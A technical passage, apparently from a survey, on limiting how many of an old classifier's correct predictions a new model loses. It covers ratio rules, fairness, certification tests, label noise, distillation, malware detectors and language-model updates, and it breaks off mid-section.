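With three or more classes, reversing is no longer the only alternative to keeping the old prediction. If the old class has probability p and the best alternative has probability q, switching changes expected accuracy by q − p and causes a loss with probability p. Switching is worthwhile when:

q / p > 1 + λ

With two classes, q is 1 − p and the rule is the same as before. With more classes, the two kinds of limit can rank cases differently. Suppose the old class has a probability of 30% and the alternative 60% in one case, and 2% and 25% in another. A limit on total churn favours changing the first, because the difference is 30 points, compared with 23 in the second. A loss-only limit favours changing the second, because the alternative is 12.5 times as likely as the old class, compared with twice as likely in the first. Most changes like the second would replace one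 wrong answer with another, which adds to total churn but causes no loss.

Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, proposed the same ratio rule for a slightly different problem. They imagined the owner of a large collection of unlabelled images who stores a predicted label for each image and has to decide whether to change it whenever a better classifier appears. They tested the rule on 25,000 ImageNet photographs with a series of 17 classifiers, starting from an accuracy of 56.5%:

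| When the stored label changes | Final accuracy | Losses over 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the newest classifier disagrees | 79.2% | 24,214 |
| When another label is more probable | 77.1% | 4,378 |
| When another label is over 2 times as probable | 77.1% | 3,368 |
| When another label is over 5 times as probable | 77.1% | 2,520 |
| When another label is over 10 times as probable | 77.0% | 2,112 |

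Raising the required ratio from 1 to 10 halved the loss of correct predictions and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The other 2.1 points of the accuracy shortfall were already present at a ratio of 1, so the extra protection for old labels did not cause them.

### Poor estimates and weak models

Träuble and colleagues attribute part of their results to errors in the estimated probabilities. They estimated the probability of each label from how often each classifier had been right on each class, because they considered the networks' own confidence scores unreliable. They also assumed that the classifiers make errors independently, which they acknowledge is probably not quite true because the classifiers share training data. When they re-evaluated only the most uncertain images at each update, the rule with a ratio of 10 had both higher accuracy (77.9%) and fewer losses (1,517).

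With poor estimates, the new classifier uses its allowed losses on the wrong groups. If it treats group 3 in the worked example as more doubtful than group 2, it uses its remaining 30 losses on group 3 and reaches an accuracy of 79.7% instead of 83%.

A model that is too simple has a similar problem because it may not be able to treat each group separately, as the rule assumes. A linear model, for instance, may be unable to reverse group 2 without also reversing group 3. A single such model could reverse only group 1 within the 5% limit, for an accuracy of 79%, while a random mixture of two models could reach 81%.

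Protecting old predictions can also raise accuracy if the new training data are worse than the old. Srivastava and colleagues tested a penalty that gives extra weight to examples the old classifier got right. This penalty leads to the same threshold of 1/(2 + λ). When some of the new labels were wrong, it improved both accuracy and the share of old correct predictions kept. Accuracy was still lower than it would have been with clean labels, and was often lower in the affected subgroup than overall.

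### Applying the rule after training

A team can apply the limit after training instead of during it, which is called post-processing. It trains a model in the usual way to estimate the probability of each class, then uses those estimates to decide which old predictions to change.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* gives a general method for this. The paper proves that, for each case, the best classifier under a set of limits chooses the class with the lowest sum of expected error and weighted penalties, with one penalty and one weight λ for each limit. It needs to choose at random only when classes tie. In the paper's churn example, the penalty is 1 for any class that differs from the old prediction, so the classifier changes a prediction only if the new class is more probable than the old one by at least λ.

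Loss-only churn fits the same framework if the penalty for changing a prediction is the probability that the old prediction was right. This gives the ratio rule above. Each regional limit adds a penalty that applies only to cases from that region.

The method uses labelled examples to estimate the class probabilities and unlabelled examples to find λ. The paper proves that the expected violation is at most the error in the estimated costs, plus a term roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled examples. A hundred times as many unlabelled examples make that term about ten times smaller. The guarantee on accuracy has the same form but also depends on the error in the estimated class probabilities.

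The guarantee is stronger for total churn than for loss-only churn. A changed prediction's contribution to total churn is known exactly, because it depends only on whether the two classifiers' predictions differ. For loss-only churn, the contribution is the estimated probability that the old classifier was right, and unlabelled examples cannot correct that estimate. If the old classifier is estimated to be right on 20% of group 2 but is actually right on 30%, reversing groups 1 and 2 will lose 35 correct predictions instead of the estimated 25. The paper's experiments covered abstention and fairness but not churn, so they do not show how large such errors are in practice.

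In *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021), Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues derived a different rule for a "soft" limit, which restricts how far the new classifier's probabilities can move from the old one's. For common measures of error, the best classifier is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the old classifier's probabilities. This protects predictions that the old classifier made confidently, whether or not they were right. Suppose two old predictions each have a 30% chance of being right, so a limit on losses would treat them alike, but the old classifier was 90% confident in one and 60% confident in the other. With equal weights, the averages are 60% and 45%, so the new classifier keeps the first prediction and reverses the second.

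### How should a team choose the limit?

It is sensible to start by training without a limit and counting the correct predictions lost in each region. A limit above that level doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier already meets it. A somewhat lower limit often doesn't reduce accuracy either, since some losses come from chance differences between training runs. Jiang and colleagues measured the equivalent for total churn by finding the lowest churn among models at least as accurate as one retrained from scratch. On an electricity dataset, churn fell from 18.2% to 9.0%. They argue that practitioners are unlikely to give up accuracy to reduce churn, but a team whose users depend heavily on the old predictions might do so.

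Below that level, the team can try several limits and compare what each additional loss buys. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* provides unusually clear figures. The study's model had to answer 5,626 questions about images and decline another 5,052 that had no valid answer. At first it declined 54.6% of the latter:

- With a threshold set to lose no correct answers, it declined 61.9%.
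- With a limit of 0.5%, it declined 74.1% and lost 8 correct answers.
- With the default threshold, it declined 92.2% and lost 298.

The first 8 losses therefore added about 76 correct refusals each, and the next 290 added about 3 each. A team could reasonably accept the first trade-off and reject the second. Changing the threshold required no retraining, so it was easy to compare limits.

The benefit of limiting losses will differ between applications. *RAGFlip* found that replacing the search component of a question-answering system helped more queries than it harmed in all 45 conditions tested, but every replacement harmed some. Combining the old and new components reduced those losses, and the effect on the net gain varied with the documents, the component and the method of combination.

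A team can also choose the limit by weighing the harm of a loss against the benefit of a gain. If it judges that a loss does three times as much harm as a gain does good, the new classifier should change a prediction only when the alternative is more than three times as likely to be right. In the worked example, the classifier should then reverse group 1, with five losses (0.7%), but not group 2, where the ratio is 70 to 30. A 5% limit would be too loose for this team, because training accepts losses up to the limit whenever doing so raises accuracy at all.

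The limit should also reflect how often the team replaces its classifier. If each update loses 5% of the previous classifier's correct predictions, spread evenly across them, only about 60% of the original correct predictions stay correct through all ten of the first ten updates. Träuble and colleagues found that losses built up at a roughly constant rate over their 16 updates. A team that updates every month may need a much tighter limit than one that updates every few years, or a second limit that compares each new classifier with an older one.

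### Outdated and unfair classifiers

A loss-only limit protects only old predictions that match the labels. If the right answer has changed and the team has up-to-date labels, switching to the new answer doesn't count against the limit. For example, a spam filter may have been right to let through emails from a company whose address spammers have since taken over. Blocking those emails counts as a gain with new labels, but with last year's labels it counts as a loss, and the limit protects an outdated prediction.

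Labels can also reflect past unfairness. Cotter and colleagues warn that fairness goals based on labels are less compelling when the training data conflict with the aims of the policy, and the same is true of a loss-only limit. If a bank has no repayment records for people it rejected and labels them all as likely to default, every past rejection looks like a correct prediction.

Even with accurate labels, the limit can preserve an old classifier's preference for one kind of error. Suppose an old classifier rejects all 1,000 loan applicants in a region, of whom 200 would have repaid. It is right about the other 800, so a 5% limit lets the new classifier approve at most 40 people who would default. If the new classifier can only find 150 of the applicants who would repay by also approving 100 who would default, the limit prevents it from doing so, even though accuracy would rise from 80% to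 85%. If it chose at random from those 250 people, it could approve about 60 who would repay before reaching the limit. A team that considers the old classifier too strict should loosen or remove the limit in that region.

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, studied how to make an unfair classifier fairer while limiting total churn. They want few changes because experts may have spent a lot of time and money validating the old classifier. With a limit of zero, the new classifier has to make the same predictions as the old one, so it is just as unfair. A looser limit leaves more room for correction.

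Di Gennaro and colleagues use the ratio between two groups' approval rates as one measure of fairness. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the old classifier approves 500 in one and 300 in the other, for a ratio of 0.6. A 5% limit on total churn allows 100 changes. Approving 100 more people in the second group raises the ratio to 0.8, while rejecting 100 more in the first raises it to 0.75. They prove that, until the rates are equal, one of these two strategies is always at least as good as a combination of them. They prove this without considering whether the changed predictions are accurate.

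A loss-only limit takes accuracy into account. Approving people in the second group who would repay uses none of the allowance, so the new classifier could equalise the two rates without any losses if it could find 200 such people among those the old one rejected. Rejecting people in the first group who would have repaid always counts as a loss.

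## Does the limit hold on new data and in small regions?

A new classifier can lose 5% of the old classifier's correct predictions on a region's training examples but 7% on new cases from that region. One cause is chance, since the training examples are only a sample of the region's cases and the loss rate among them differs somewhat from the true rate. The other is overfitting, where a flexible model learns to get particular training examples right without learning to get similar cases right.

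Chance matters most when a limit is binding, meaning that the new classifier would be more accurate if the limit were looser. Training then pushes the measured loss rate up to the 5% limit, and the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that the probability of meeting a binding limit in the whole population approaches one half as the training set grows. More training data make the typical excess smaller but don't make exceeding the limit less likely.

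Several binding limits are even less likely to all hold at once. Chance errors are nearly independent between regions that share no examples, so if ten such regions each have a binding limit with a one-half chance of holding, all ten would hold only about one time in 1,000 (0.5^10).

### Missed limits in 16 countries

Cotter and colleagues saw a larger failure in the experiment on matching business descriptions. The classifier had to recognise at least 95% of the true matches in each of 16 countries, among chains and among other businesses. A further requirement stopped accuracy on other businesses from falling more than 10 points below accuracy on chains. There were 11,560 training examples and 3,856 test examples. The table shows how far each classifier was from meeting its worst requirement:

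| Training | Model used | Test error | Worst violation, training data | Worst violation, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | – | 15.2% | 17.3 points | 23.6 points |
| True counts, elaborate | Reduced mixture | 19.8% | 0 | 9.0 points |
| True counts, simpler | Reduced mixture | 20.6% | 0 | 7.5 points |
| Hinge only | Reduced mixture | 25.4% | 0 | 2.8 points |
| Hinge only | All saved models | 34.5% | 2.6 points inside | 0.8 points inside |

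All three reduced mixtures met every requirement on the training data and missed at least one on the test data. The only classifier that met them all on the test data had more than twice the error of the one trained without requirements. Cotter and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples from some countries. The search filter had more than 100 times as many training examples, but with the elaborate version's reduced mixture, the figure for its worst region still rose from exactly 5% on the training data to 6.3% on the test data.

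Part of the 9-point figure may be measurement error, because it is the worst of 19 results. If each country had 50 true matches in the test set and the classifier's true rate of recognising matches were 95% everywhere, it would miss two or three matches in a typical country. In whichever of the 16 countries had the most misses by chance, it would miss between five and six on average, or about 11%, which would look like a 6-point violation.

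A group can be too small for a requirement to hold on new data, even when the dataset is large. Cotter and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier had to identify high earners at close to the overall rate in each of four groups defined by race and sex. The training set held 34,189 people, but only 345 of them counted toward the requirement for Black people, and only 179 people in the test set did. With the elaborate version's reduced mixture, the worst violation was 1.8 points on the training data and 5.6 points on the test data, the same as with no requirements.

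### How much slack to leave

Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners to expect this problem and to leave some slack, especially when a limit is based on few examples. For loss-only churn, the team would train with a stricter limit than the one it needs to meet in use.

A standard margin for sampling error gives a starting point. If a region has n old correct predictions and the new classifier loses a fraction r of them, the team can require:

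r + 1.645 × √(r(1 − r) / n) ≤ 0.05

The square root is the standard error of the loss rate, and 1.645 standard errors correspond to 95% confidence. In the earlier example, region 1 had 9,000 old correct predictions and region 2 had 500. The margin lowers the number of losses allowed in region 1 from 450 to 417, which is 4.6% of its old correct predictions, and in region 2 from 25 to 18, which is 3.6%. The same confidence therefore requires a stricter limit in the smaller region, which rules out more possible gains there.

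This formula fails in very small regions. If a new classifier loses none of the old classifier's 50 correct predictions in a region, the estimated standard error and the margin are both zero. But a classifier with a true loss rate of 5% would have an 8% chance of producing the same result.

Xue and colleagues build a similar margin into training. Their method requires the limit to be written as an average. For a 5% limit, each old correct prediction in the region can count as 0.95 if the new classifier loses it and −0.05 otherwise, and the limit holds when the average is zero or below. The method then lets the example weights vary slightly from equal, and requires the limit to hold even under the least favourable weights, which count lost predictions more heavily. The user chooses the probability of meeting the limit, which determines how far the weights can move.

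With a large sample, this has almost the same effect as adding the margin directly. Xue and colleagues prefer it because the direct margin can make a convex training problem non-convex and requires a separate estimate of how much the results vary.

They tested the method on the Adult data, using a linear model and a limit on the gap between the rates at which it predicted high income for men and for women. Over 100 runs, ordinary training met the limit on test data about half the time, as their proof predicts. When they set their method to meet the limit in a chosen share of runs, from 60% to 95%, it did so about that often. The 95% setting added about 2 percentage points to the classification error.

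For the limits in several regions to hold together, each must hold with higher probability. If ten independent limits each hold with probability 95%, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. If each holds with probability 99.5%, all ten hold about 95% of the time. Some regions may be well within their limits without a margin, so Xue and colleagues suggest training once without margins, seeing which limits bind, and adding margins only to those.

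Their proofs cover the case where the sample grows while the model stays the same size, so they offer little assurance about a large neural network that can memorise its training examples.

### Separate data for the two players

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) addresses overfitting more directly. It keeps the two-player method but splits the training data in half. The model player learns from one half, and the multiplier player measures violations on the other. If the model merely memorises its half, it will still lose correct predictions in the other half, and the multipliers will rise.

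The second half can influence the model only through the multipliers. With ten regions, there are only about ten multipliers, while the model has thousands or millions of weights. Cotter and colleagues prove that, as a result, the gap between the violation on the second half and the true violation has a bound that does not depend on the size of the model. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in that half and grows roughly with the square root of the number of limits. As with the original two-player method, the proof covers idealised versions of the algorithm, but the experiments used simpler ones.

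They compared this approach with giving both players all the data. The table shows averages over 100 runs of the elaborate version:

| Task | Test error, shared data | Test error, split data | Worst test violation, shared data | Worst test violation, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates in communities | 17.3% | 19.9% | 2.2 points | 0.8 points inside |
| Income (Adult) | 15.6% | 16.9% | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
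| Reoffending | 35.3% | 37.8% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Business matching | 22.2% | 22.1% | 7.3 points | 7.2 points |

Splitting the data reduced violations on three of the four tasks but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 points, probably because the model learned from only half the examples. Splitting did not help on the fourth task, business matching. With the simpler version of the method, it raised the error on that task from 23.2% to 26.7% and left the violation at about 4 points.

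This is probably because overfitting was not the main problem there. With shared data, the business-matching model's error was only 0.6 points higher on test data than on training data, compared with 13.7 points for the reoffending model. Splitting the data stops a model from meeting its limits by memorising examples, but it also halves the already small number of examples available for measuring violations in a small country.

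The experiments also did not compare splitting the data with training under a stricter limit. A team with a simple model and a few small regions should probably try the stricter limit first, because it lets the model learn from all the data.

### Checking a finished classifier

These methods make it more likely that a classifier will meet its limits, but a team still needs to check the particular one it plans to deploy. It can do so in each region with an exact binomial test:

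1. Draw a fresh random sample of the region's current cases and label them.
2. Keep the cases that the old classifier got right. Call their number n.
3. Run the new classifier on these cases and count the losses, k.
4. Find the highest true loss rate that would still produce k or fewer losses at least 5% of the time.

The last step gives an upper bound on the loss rate with 95% confidence. The classifier passes if this bound is no higher than 5%. A classifier whose true loss rate is above 5% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

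If a new classifier loses 5% of the old correct predictions in a region, the chance of seeing no losses among n sampled predictions is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the team needs at least 59 old correct predictions to certify the region, even if none are lost.

With a 5% risk in each of ten regions, the overall chance of approving a classifier that breaks a limit somewhere could be large. To keep the total risk to 5%, the team can allow 0.5% in each region. Each region then needs 104 cases that the old classifier got right, with none lost by the new one. If the old classifier is right 60% of the time, that takes about 175 labelled cases per region, or 1,750 in all.

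Each loss raises the number required:

| Losses found | Old correct predictions needed, one region | Old correct predictions needed in each of ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 104 |
| 1 | 93 | 146 |
| 2 | 124 | 182 |
| 3 | 153 | 216 |
| 4 | 181 | 248 |
| 5 | 208 | 279 |

Suppose a team checks one region with 200 predictions that the old classifier got right and finds four losses. The measured loss rate is 2% and the upper bound is 4.5%, so the new classifier passes. With a fifth loss, the measured rate would be 2.5%, but the upper bound would be 5.2% and the new classifier would fail. If the region were one of ten sharing the risk, it could have at most two losses and still pass.

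The minimum sample is rarely a sensible choice, because a good classifier can easily fail. A classifier with a true loss rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a loss. For an 80% chance of passing, a classifier with a true rate of 2% must be tested on about 234 cases that the old classifier got right. At 4%, the number rises to roughly 2,700. A team can hardly ever certify a classifier whose true loss rate is just under the limit, which is another reason to leave slack in training.

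The test is valid only if the sample was not used to train or choose the classifier. A team that tests five candidates on the same sample and deploys whichever passes has to divide the 5% risk among them as well. It also has to fix the sample size in advance, because collecting more cases after each failure gives a bad classifier extra chances to pass. The same test works for a random mixture of models if the program draws a model afresh for each case. The result applies only to the trained classifier that was tested, so retraining with a new random seed requires a new test.

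In some regions, the old classifier may have made fewer than 59 correct predictions. The team can combine such a region with a similar one, but then neither has its own limit. Otherwise, the team can keep using the old classifier in the small region.

### Wrong labels

The binomial test treats every label as correct. Suppose there are two classes, the old classifier is truly right on 60% of cases, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The new classifier is perfect:

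| Old classifier | Label | Share of all cases | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54% | Old correct prediction, kept |
| Right | Wrong | 6% | Both classifiers appear wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 36% | Gain |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4% | Old correct prediction, lost |

The old classifier appears to be right on 54% + 4% = 58% of cases, and the perfect classifier appears to lose 4/58 of these, or 6.9%. It would fail a 5% limit even though it lost no correct predictions. Under these assumptions, a label error rate of just over 7% is enough to make a perfect classifier fail.

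With the same labels, a worse classifier can pass. If it corrected none of the old errors and lost 5.3% of the truly correct predictions, it would appear to lose only 4.9%. A loss-only limit therefore also partly limits gains when labels contain random errors.

The effect is stronger if the wrong labels tend to match the old classifier's predictions, which can happen when labellers see those predictions before deciding. If 10% of all labels are wrong and each repeats an old error, the perfect classifier appears to lose 10/70, or 14.3%.

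A team can reduce the problem by having experts relabel every case on which the two classifiers disagree. Rechecking only the apparent losses would remove the false ones but miss real losses that look like gains because their labels are wrong.

Careful labels can also help in training. Cotter and colleagues ran another experiment with 70,874 training examples that had unreliable labels and 1,814 that experts had labelled. A classifier trained on the unreliable labels alone was wrong on about 36% of the expert-labelled examples. When they required an error of at most 33% on those examples, the best single model from the elaborate version met the requirement, and its error on test data with unreliable labels stayed at about 35%. They checked the requirement on the same 1,814 examples used in training, so the result does not show how well it would hold on new ones. A team could apply a loss-only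 limit to expert-labelled examples in the same way.

Wrong training labels can also cause real losses, as in the simulated receipt update by Srivastava and colleagues, which used clean test labels. If a team's test labels confuse zero with the letter o in the same way as its training labels, a zero that the new classifier reads as an o may count as correct, and the loss won't appear in the test results.

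### Changes in the data

A limit that holds on today's sample may not hold if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a new classifier loses 2% of the old correct predictions in a region for searches typed on computers and 12% for those typed on phones. If phones account for 20% of the region's old correct predictions, the overall loss rate is 4%. If their share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 6% and breaks a 5% limit, even though the classifier and its loss rate on each device are the same as before.

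The source of the data can greatly affect how many correct predictions an update loses. Träuble and colleagues applied the same series of 17 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, to new ImageNet photographs and to ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied conditions. When each classifier simply replaced the one before, the average update lost 8.6% of the previous classifier's correct predictions on ImageNet and 27.4% on ObjectNet.

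As a share of all images, the losses were almost the same, at 6.1% and 5.6%. But the classifiers were much less accurate on ObjectNet, where even the last one was right only 32% of the time, so the losses there were a larger share of the predictions that had been correct. A team that divides losses by all examples could miss this deterioration.

*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) suggests a way to prepare for changes in the mix of cases. It describes a game in which one player chooses a classifier and its opponent chooses the training example weights and pair of groups that most violate a fairness limit. The same approach could make a loss-only limit hold for a range of mixes, such as phone shares from 10% to 50%. It would probably reduce accuracy, and it could not protect kinds of case missing from the training data.

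The calibrated method of Xue and colleagues also varies the weights, but only enough to allow for sampling error. The weights can vary less as the sample grows, so the method gives very little protection against real changes in the data.

Repeating the binomial test on recent cases is the more dependable safeguard. The team has to keep a working copy of the old classifier to find out which of those cases that classifier would have got right.

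### Losses over several updates

Losses over repeated updates can add up faster than in the earlier estimate, which assumed they were spread evenly. Suppose the first classifier gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. Each update loses 40 of the previous classifier's correct predictions, or 5%, and corrects 40 errors, so accuracy stays at 80%. If all the losses fall on cases that the first classifier got right, and no later update recovers them, five updates remove 200 of its 800 correct predictions, or 25%.

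That is the worst case at constant accuracy. There is evidence that different updates lose different cases; if every update lost the same few borderline cases, losses would add up more slowly. When Srivastava and colleagues changed only the random seed of their credit-risk classifiers, a typical pair had about 77 losses among the 1,973 test cases. Across all 25 pairs, about 800 different cases were lost at least once, and the total rose steeply over the first five pairs.

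Adding up the losses from each update can also exaggerate the lasting damage. The 16 updates in the ImageNet series caused 24,214 losses, but the last classifier was wrong on only 5,200 of the 25,000 photographs, so at most 5,200 of the first classifier's correct predictions were wrong at the end. Most of the losses were therefore temporary or affected predictions that an earlier update had corrected. Temporary losses can still harm users. In an example from Träuble and colleagues, someone who searches a photo collection by its automatic tags will lose trust in the search if the errors keep changing.

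A second limit, measured against an older classifier, controls the lasting damage. For example, a team might allow 5% losses against the previous classifier and 10% against a fixed reference, such as the version in use a year ago. In the example with 1,000 cases, the second limit would allow the first two updates but not the third. Both limits have the same mathematical form, so the training method does not change.

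One labelled sample can serve both tests if the team runs all three classifiers on it. Ten regions now have 20 limits in total, so an equal share of the 5% risk is 0.25% per limit. If there are no losses, testing a 5% limit then requires 117 of the old classifier's correct predictions in each region instead of 104, and testing the 10% limit requires 57 of the reference classifier's correct predictions in each region.

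## What other methods preserve correct predictions, and do they work for language models?

Besides explicit limits, other methods protect old correct predictions by training the new classifier to stay close to the old one, or by using both classifiers to make each prediction. These methods usually reduce the number of correct predictions lost, with little effect on overall accuracy, but most offer no way to keep losses below a set level such as 5%, either overall or in each region.

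### Training towards the old classifier

In 2016, Cormier and colleagues changed the labels that the new model learns from. With two classes, each label is 1 or −1, and the old model's prediction is the sign of its score. If the old model was right, the new target is a weighted average of its score and the label. If it was wrong, the target is the label multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. With the averaging weight and the multiplier both at 0.5, a positive example that the old model scored at 0.2 gets a target of 0.6, and one it scored at −0.2 gets 0.5.

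They tested this on three datasets with three types of model, and churn fell in all nine cases, by 14% to 46%. Together with the win-loss ratios, these figures imply that losses also fell in every case, by 6% to 50%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in eight cases and fell by 0.4 points in the ninth.

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty that, like the one Srivastava and colleagues tested, gives extra weight to examples the old classifier got right. Yan and colleagues tried a penalty of this form when they trained the same type of image classifier twice. Losses fell from 6.4% to 5.7% of all images on ImageNet but rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on iNaturalist. They explain that it is hard to find a weight that protects the old correct predictions without making the network memorise those training images.

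Distillation uses more information from the old model by training the new model on a mixture of the true label and the old model's probabilities. If an email is spam and the old filter gave spam a probability of 70%, an equal mixture gives a target of 85%. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with the right mixing weight, the best classifier for these targets is also the best one under the "soft" limit on total churn described earlier. The right weight is unknown, so they trained a model with each of nine weights and compared the results.

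They trained each old model on 1,000 examples and each new one on 2,000. In their two main comparisons, which covered 24 datasets, distillation had the lowest churn every time among models at least as accurate as one retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch changed 52.0% of predictions, a version of the 2016 method 45.8%, and distillation 29.1%.

With two classes and equal accuracy, lower churn also means fewer losses. On the electricity dataset, losses must have fallen by at least 4.6% of all examples.

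Jiang and colleagues also proved that soft churn on new data exceeds the limit by at most a sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof covers a mixture of the trained models, but their experiments used a single model. The limit applies to the dataset as a whole. Setting a separate limit for each region would require a mixing weight for each, and these weights would be as hard to tune as hand-chosen penalties.

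Ordinary distillation also teaches the new model the old one's errors. Yan and colleagues reduced this problem with focal distillation, which gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right. When they used it to retrain the same type of network on the same data, the share of old correct predictions lost fell from 9.2% to 3.4% on ImageNet and from 13.1% to 4.6% on iNaturalist. The error rate was higher than after ordinary retraining, by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.7 points on iNaturalist.

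Both results are under 5%, but this was an easy test, because the second network had no new data to learn from.

### Combining models

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights, which cancels out many of their chance differences. Yan and colleagues replaced both the old and the new classifier with ensembles that had about 16 times as many weights. On ImageNet, the share of old correct predictions that were lost fell to 2.3%, and the error rate fell from 30% to 26%. But every prediction requires running all the networks.

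Two later methods combine an old model with a new one. Weight interpolation, which Schumann and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the internal weights of the two models to produce a single model. *RAGFlip* describes interpolation as a way to reduce losses while keeping the gains from the update. Gated fusion, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs both models and uses a learned "gate" to set how much each prediction counts in each case. A team could shift either combination towards the old model until losses on a labelled sample were low enough, but neither method sets a limit itself.

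### Updates that add new classes

Losses are especially likely when an update adds new classes. A classifier with a class for cats but none for dogs can safely label many furry animals as cats. Once a dog class is added, some pictures of cats lie close to the boundary between the two classes, and a small change in the model can cause it to misclassify them.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* proposes adding a fixed bonus to the score of every new class during training. Suppose "dog" is a new class, and a picture of a cat scores 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". With a bonus of 1.5, "dog" scores 3.5, so the picture counts as an error and training pushes the two scores further apart. The finished model predicts without the bonus, so "cat" has a larger lead.

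For a picture of a dog, the bonus instead makes the correct answer too easy to reach during training, so the model learns to recognize dogs less well. To compensate, the method adds focal distillation from both the old model and a new one trained on all the classes in the ordinary way.

In one test, the old classifier knew 500 of the ImageNet classes and the new one had to learn all 1,000. The table shows losses as a percentage of old correct predictions. It also shows the error rate on the 500 new classes, which follows from the published error rates for the old classes and for all classes:

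| Training | Losses, same network | Error on new classes, same network | Losses, larger network | Error on new classes, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.3% | 37.4% | 8.2% | 30.4% |
| Focal distillation | 10.9% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| Distillation from an ensemble | 10.2% | 37.0% | 5.7% | 28.3% |
| Margin-preserving | 8.2% | 40.8% | 5.1% | 30.7% |

Margin-preserving training lost the fewest correct predictions in both tests. With the same network, however, its error rate on new-class images was about 3.5 points higher than that of ordinary training. This increase doesn't show in the overall error rate, which stayed at about 33%. With a larger network, the increase almost disappeared.

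None of these results meets a 5% limit, but a variant that matches the models' raw scores instead of their probabilities reached 4.7% with the larger network. Increasing the bonus generally reduces losses further, but the same bonus applies to every new class. The published figures are also averages over all the old classes, so a single class could have much larger losses than the average.

### Malware detectors

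Antivirus companies must update their detectors often because malware keeps changing, but they receive too many new samples to retrain on all their data each time. Many researchers therefore study continual learning, which updates a model mainly on the newest data. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) measures how often these updates make a detector miss malware it previously caught. Attackers can reuse or slightly modify old malware, so these misses can expose users to threats they thought were gone.

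They updated a small neural network with three months of apps at a time, using two collections called ELSA and TESSERACT. After each update, they tested it on apps from the current and earlier periods. The table shows the average percentage of malware lost per update and the percentage detected:

| Training at each update | Lost, ELSA | Detected, ELSA | Lost, TESSERACT | Detected, TESSERACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
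| Newest data only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| Newest data, with focal distillation | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| All data so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

Focal distillation reduced the number of correct predictions lost on both collections, but on TESSERACT the detector also caught 3.6 points less malware. The old detector's errors probably contributed to this drop, because distillation gave every example a weight of 1, plus an extra 0.5 if the old detector had classified it correctly. Training therefore also pulled the new detector towards the old one's mistakes. Users are worse off if each update keeps more of the old detector's correct detections but lets more malware through overall.

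Retraining on all the data detected the most malware on both collections and had by far the fewest losses on TESSERACT. A team that can store and reuse its old data should therefore try this first.

Ghiani and colleagues counted losses separately for malware and harmless apps, which is close to measuring them by region. Ordinary updates on ELSA lost correct predictions for 3.17% of malware but only 0.48% of harmless apps. Focal distillation reduced both figures, but it has no separate limit for either group.

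A team can use any of these training methods and then check the classifier in each region with the binomial test described earlier. If one region fails, the team can strengthen the pull towards the old model and retrain. But one setting usually controls the pull in every region, so protecting the worst region also prevents gains in regions already within their limits.

### How many correct answers do language models lose?

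For language models, loss-only churn is easiest to measure on questions with answers that can be marked right or wrong. Sheng and Lu tested five updates of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and two of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the new one lost:

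| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
| HumanEval | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

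Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 cases, but only three would meet a 5% limit. The Mistral update lost more than half of the old model's correct answers on MATH while accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Lucky guesses explain part of the losses on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, the models were not much more accurate than random guessing, which would get 25% right. If the old model guessed correctly and the new one also guesses, the new one has a 75% chance of getting the question wrong. The models also had to answer these questions without reasoning step by step first.

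All the models in these updates had 7 to 9 billion weights and came out between December 2023 and April 2025. Larger, newer models may lose fewer correct answers, particularly on tests they now answer almost perfectly.

In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues proposed MUSCLE, an early method for reducing the loss of correct predictions. According to Sheng and Lu, MUSCLE trains an adapter, a small addition to the model, to make the new version more compatible with the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for a method that requires no retraining.

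### Sending risky questions back to the old model

If a team could predict which correct answers an update will lose, it could send those questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. They scored each sign by the chance that a randomly chosen lost answer looks riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

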